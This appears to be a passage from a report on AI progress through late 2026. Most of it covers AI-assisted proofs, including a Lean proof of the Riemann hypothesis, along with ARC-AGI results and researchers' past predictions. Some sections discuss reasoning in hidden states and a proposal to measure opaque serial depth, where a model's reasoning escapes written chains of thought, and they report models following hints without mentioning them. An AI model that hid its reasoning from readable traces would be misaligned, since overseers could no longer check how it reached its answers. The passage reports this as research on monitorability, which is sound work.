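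It is unclear how common this planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Results from open models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of planned rhymes in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in the Qwen3 family and argued in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that larger models plan more.

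But *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no plan at the line break in the open models it tested. Changing the models' activity at that point did not affect the rhyme. Its method starts from features that make a model write a rhyming word, so it could miss a plan stored in some other form. A hidden state can also contain information about the rhyme that the model never uses. To rule this out, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) requires that replacing the state with one from a different poem make the model switch to that poem's rhyme.

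### How much models can do without writing

Claude 3.5 Haiku could combine two facts without writing either one down. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found that internal features representing Texas were active before the model answered. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer became Sacramento. The model also associated Dallas with Austin more directly, but the swap shows that the intermediate step affected the answer.

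Newer models can do more without written steps. Dhoot compared models' accuracy with and without written steps on five kinds of coded hint. Nearly every model decoded nearly every hint when it could write out steps. When they had to answer immediately, almost all could still solve short elimination puzzles, but GPT-OSS-120B and OLMo3-32B could decode almost nothing. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could still decode hints based on multiplying numbers of up to five digits, which most of the others could not.

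This result shows that the two models can do a short calculation in their hidden states, but not that they can do long multiplication there. The hint was a product such as 42,098 × 4,657, whose remainder after division by 4 identified one of four options. That remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number. Here 98 leaves 2 and 57 leaves 1, so the product leaves 2 × 1 = 2. A model that used this shortcut would be about as accurate with long numbers as with short ones, and Dhoot found that accuracy hardly changed with length.

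Dhoot also found that models usually wrote out their reasoning even when they did not need to. Across all combinations of model and task, they followed a hint without mentioning it in fewer than 30 per cent of cases. Because the written steps were unnecessary, different training could remove them.

### Models that reason in hidden states

Some researchers want models to reason without text, partly because words are a slow and restrictive way to store intermediate results. The best-known method, Coconut, takes the vector at the end of a forward pass and feeds it back in as the next input, without first converting it into a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this as

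hₜ = F(x, e₁, …, eₜ) and eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ),

where x is the question, F is the transformer, hₜ is the hidden state after t internal steps, and g either leaves that state unchanged or adjusts it to serve as the next input, eₜ₊₁. After a set number of internal steps, the model goes back to writing tokens. Coconut learns this gradually, as its developers replace more and more of the written steps in its training examples with internal ones.

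Another approach, the looped transformer, sends the hidden states through the same layers several times. GPT-4's predecessors had no such loop, which was a large part of the argument that language models could not deliberate. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) reports that small looped networks have solved Sudoku and maze problems, and that researchers have begun to use the design for general language models.

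These methods remain a minor alternative to written reasoning. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) says existing ones typically use only about ten internal steps, while R1-Zero wrote thousands of tokens. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes models that reason internally as fragile and hard to train, and cites a report that training one looped model could take as much computation as training an ordinary model ten times its size.

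If models that reason in hidden states improve, a written chain of thought will reveal less about how a model reached its answer. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes that companies measure the longest series of computing steps a model can carry out without passing through something people can read, such as written tokens. For an ordinary transformer, the number of layers sets that limit, however much the model writes. Each time a model feeds a hidden state back in, it adds another pass through all its layers, so ten internal steps would make the unreadable series about eleven times as long.

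## Tests named in advance and how they came out

Some people in this dispute had said in advance what a machine would have to do to show a significant advance, and by late 2026 several of their tests had results. In March 2023 Bubeck told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that people did not know how to prove. He called this a very clear frontier and said there would be no ambiguity once a system crossed it. He thought it plausible, but not certain, that one would. He imagined GPT-5 proving the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, using concepts no human could understand. He supposed this would count as a proof, but wondered whether it was what people had wanted.

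### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = the product of 1 / (1 − p⁻ˢ) over all primes p.

The product on the right connects the function to prime numbers. Mathematicians extend the function to complex values of s, and Riemann conjectured that, apart from known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, it is zero only where the real part of s is 1/2. If he was right, the primes stay close to their expected frequency. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual estimate is about 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that the estimate can't be off by more than about 550 at that point.

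On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the archive has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with some 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The claimed proof also covers the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which deal with primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13.

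People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and nearly all are wrong. This one took a day to confirm. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
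3. Two independent programs confirmed that his theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step, accepted the proof, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. The hypothesis is therefore proved, without anyone having to read the 17 million lines.

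Hardly anyone can explain why it is true, though. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results from the same day. An expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said Alpöge's sketch of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person". Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered large parts of the proof. He drafted a prose version with Claude that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and decided not to publish it.

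Bubeck had imagined almost exactly this, but the proof may become readable. Within five days Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, or 300,000 in an edition meant for readers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the compact version passed all its checks too. He has also begun a guide for human readers, now 265 pages long, which reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements it doesn't yet prove. The proof seems to be hard to read more because of the amount of mathematics in it than because the mathematics is strange. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

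### How much the human did

Alpöge's note describes who contributed what, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes it at length. The proof descends from a method that Stepanov used on a similar problem about curves. Suppose a polynomial of degree D vanishes at N points, and does so m times over at each. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so

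N × m ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D / m.

Building a low-degree polynomial with many repeated zeros gives a tight limit on the number of points. The method had not worked for Riemann's original problem because whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the project to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating repeated zeros with a chain of "theta lifts", each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes of length X, it suggested using √X lifts, so a sum up to a million would use a thousand. Alpöge expected this alone to astonish other mathematicians, and he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

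His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November, but the work began earlier. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Quanta Magazine judged that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

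Nearly everything known about who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude and announced the proof the day after the company's shares began trading. He rejects the cynical explanation of the timing. Whatever his motives, the checks can settle whether the proof is correct, but not who had which idea. He says Claude supplied a central idea and most of the later work, while a specialist chose the direction. Nobody has shown that Claude could have produced the proof alone.

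The proof also severely tests LeCun's argument that errors accumulate. A model that could never repair a mistake would have to go wrong less than once in about 25 million lines to have an even chance of getting 17 million right. Claude much more likely made many mistakes and corrected them. Lean helped by rejecting faulty steps and showing where the faults were. In 2023, GPT-4 could often fix a wrong answer once told it was wrong, and Lean gives that feedback on every line. The theorems and lemmas also averaged only about 21 lines each, so a mistake in one need not have spoiled the others.

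The proof is strong evidence that a model with a strict checker can sustain a very long argument, and weaker evidence that it can find its own errors without one. But no checker could have suggested a chain of theta lifts. There was also some evidence that day that models can find errors in proofs written in ordinary prose. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it that they found with the help of AI models.

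Few people had expected the test to come out so soon. Forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted the 2040s in July and 2035 a week before the result. Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. People had singled out this problem long in advance, so nobody can accuse Anthropic of picking an old conjecture that happened to suit its model. It is unclear whether the ability extends much beyond mathematics and programming, and Williams can imagine models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

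### Sparks versus embers

Bubeck had defended a similar prediction in public two years earlier. On 5 December 2024 he debated Tom McCoy of Yale, whose "embers" experiments had shown that GPT-4 did better when the right answer was a common piece of text. According to the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024), Bubeck proposed and McCoy opposed the motion that "current LLM scaling methodology is sufficient to generate new proof techniques", the ones "needed to resolve major open mathematical conjectures such as p!=np".

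The best indication of what the audience thought is indirect and comes from Bubeck. In an OpenAI podcast summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he recalled that 18 months earlier, at a conference, 80 per cent of the mathematicians in the room thought scaled-up language models could not solve open research problems. He didn't name the conference. It may have been this debate, but the figure is his recollection, not a recorded vote.

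The 80 per cent were wrong, whichever room they were in. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes OpenAI's announcement on 8 September of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Like the Riemann hypothesis, it was one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize.

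On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of results. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 372 problems and summarised what OpenAI had published about them.

| OpenAI's October release | |
|---|---|
| Open problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Problems with results | 372 |
| Fully solved | 63% of the 372 |
| Solved in special cases | Another 27% |
| Accompanied by a complete Lean proof | 42% |
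| Counterexamples | 78, or 21% |
| Withdrawn within four days | 3 |
| Repaired | 14 |

The model produced some result on about 9 per cent of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result, for 1 to 20 million tokens.

The number of counterexamples matters because finding one is often a different sort of achievement from proving a theorem. A model can refute a statement about all arrangements of points by finding one arrangement that breaks it, and a long enough search may turn one up. Proving the statement requires an argument that covers every arrangement. If most of the results had been counterexamples, McCoy's side could have said that the models were good at searching but had not produced the proof techniques in the motion.

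Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, and Leech and colleagues describe most of the release as general proofs. The models had also improved very quickly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that in mid-2025 the headline news was still OpenAI and Google DeepMind winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

It is harder to say whether the proofs contain new techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer called two of OpenAI's solutions "deeply creative". Both used a trick of his own, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, on two problems that he thought could hardly have been further apart. That could count as a new technique or as a new use for an old one. Sauer notes that mathematicians also reuse their tricks, and Bubeck leaves open whether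 scientific progress is ever more than clever recombination with some reasoning added. Claude's chain of theta lifts looks more like a new technique, but the experts who could judge it are still trying to understand it.

The rest of the motion can't be decided yet. P versus NP is still open. After the Riemann proof, the price on a prediction market implied a better than even chance of a solution before 2028, up from 5 per cent a week earlier, a rise Mowshowitz considered an overreaction. The motion also specified "current" methodology, and outsiders can't judge whether the methods of December 2024 would have been sufficient. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model three months before the debate, and companies have trained much stronger ones since, but they haven't said enough about their internal models to settle the question.

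Bubeck's prediction has held up far better than the scepticism he met. McCoy's experimental results remain valid, since a model can be biased towards likely text and still prove theorems.

### From coloured grids to unfamiliar games

Critics who thought models only recalled their training data had another test, ARC-AGI. Chollet designed its puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid contains green outlines. In the second, every area completely enclosed by green has turned yellow, while shapes with a gap in the outline are unchanged. The solver then gets a new grid, often of a different size, and must colour every cell correctly. Most people find this easy, and looking up facts doesn't help.

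GPT-4 and its close relatives were very bad at it.

| Model | Version of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | About 5% |
| Preview of o3, December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 76%, or 88% with much more computing |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 | Above 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 63%, or 99% with a different harness |

The first big jump in scores came with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. That fits the view that GPT-4 lacked something that longer reasoning supplied, although OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the test's public examples.

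ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, reproduces the announcement by ARC Prize, which runs the test. According to the announcement, Astra beat human performance on 96 per cent of the levels.

Astra scored 63 per cent with the first harness and 99 per cent with the second. A harness is the program that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves, and ARC Prize describes the second one as a new adapter for the provider. Only the harness changed, so most of Astra's failures with the first one were not failures to understand the games. GPT-4 had improved in a similar way on the Game of 24 when a separate program managed its attempts. Such tests measure the model and the harness together, so 63 per cent is the safer figure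 for comparing Astra with other models that used the first harness.

### What Marcus made of it

ARC Prize reported that Astra wrote itself compact notes on each game. For one game, it recorded the level, the position of a rotating hub and the length of each moving part, and listed what each control did. Marcus was impressed, and found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product built and manipulated a symbolic model in this way. He had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that represents the world in explicit symbols, as a diagram or a set of equations does, and had often met with hostility.

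Marcus has a good case that symbols are useful, because Astra depended on them in some of its most impressive work. But many of his opponents can cite the same evidence. They never denied that a network might use symbols, only that engineers had to build the symbolic machinery in by hand, and Astra seems to have written its notes as ordinary text. OpenAI hasn't explained how the system works, so engineers may have added more than is visible in the notes. Marcus said that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he expected plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

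He preferred a harder test. At the end of 2024 he had made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot and know when to laugh.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
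5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Translate any mathematical proof from ordinary language into symbols that a computer can check.

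Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, with the money going to charity. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them.

That was before the results of October and November, which bear on at least two of the tasks. The Riemann proof is a major discovery, but it is in mathematics and a human expert guided it, so it doesn't clearly meet the ninth condition. The tenth has turned out to be harder than it sounds, because a model can evidently produce a valid formal proof without translating the argument it was supposed to translate. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the fourth task, although its games are small and were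 built for the test. Several of the other tasks depend on taste, and the two men could easily disagree about whether a machine's novel deserved a Pulitzer.

### Research without an answer key

Bubeck said in the OpenAI podcast that mathematics makes a good test partly because the problems are clearly stated and nobody argues about whether an answer is right. Most research isn't like that, and Marcus expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified. Bubeck expects the success in mathematics to spread to other fields because OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics. The company is also building an "automated researcher" to work alone for long stretches. Williams thinks the Riemann proof may be an early sign of faster progress in AI itself, since making models more capable involves similar mathematical optimisation, but says nobody knows for sure.

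An expert often has to check the work when no program does. The podcast's other guest, the mathematician Ernest Ryu, solved a 42-year-old problem in optimisation with ChatGPT in twelve hours over three evenings, after making no progress in more than 40 hours without AI. He caught the model's errors, as Lean did for Claude, and steered it towards promising ideas, which was part of Alpöge's job. The long AI-generated proofs that non-mathematicians post on social media are usually wrong, according to The Decoder's summary of the podcast.

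Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that it is new. OpenAI's models found solutions to ten Erdős problems marked as open, mostly by searching the existing literature, but many people misread Bubeck's announcement as a claim of new proofs. He says the models have since produced more than ten new solutions worth publishing.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from human researchers who had not yet published their answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, which was far beyond GPT-4, but the researchers who had posed the questions reviewed the two results and rejected both.

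### Memory and new concepts

Bubeck named lasting memory and the ability to learn new concepts as the two things GPT-4 lacked for AGI with capital letters. He complained that after explaining an invented tool to GPT-4, he had to explain it again the next day.

Developers have mostly responded to that complaint with workarounds. A chatbot can now save notes about a conversation, and the program puts the relevant ones back into the context window next time. Agents do something similar by keeping files as they work, much as Astra kept notes on its games. This is often enough for a user who doesn't want to repeat tomorrow what he told the model today. But the model's weights don't change, the notes take up room in the context window, and rereading a description of a skill isn't the same as having practised it. ChatGPT already had notes of this kind when Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no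 points for storing new long-term memories.

Models have become much better at learning within a single session. GPT-4 fell back on the usual meanings when an invented tool worked in reverse, but Astra could work out the rules of an unfamiliar game from its own attempts. To learn something permanently, a model generally still needs what Bubeck called "the big crank of retraining". A new session with the model that helped Alpöge would presumably not have the proof until someone gave it the files.
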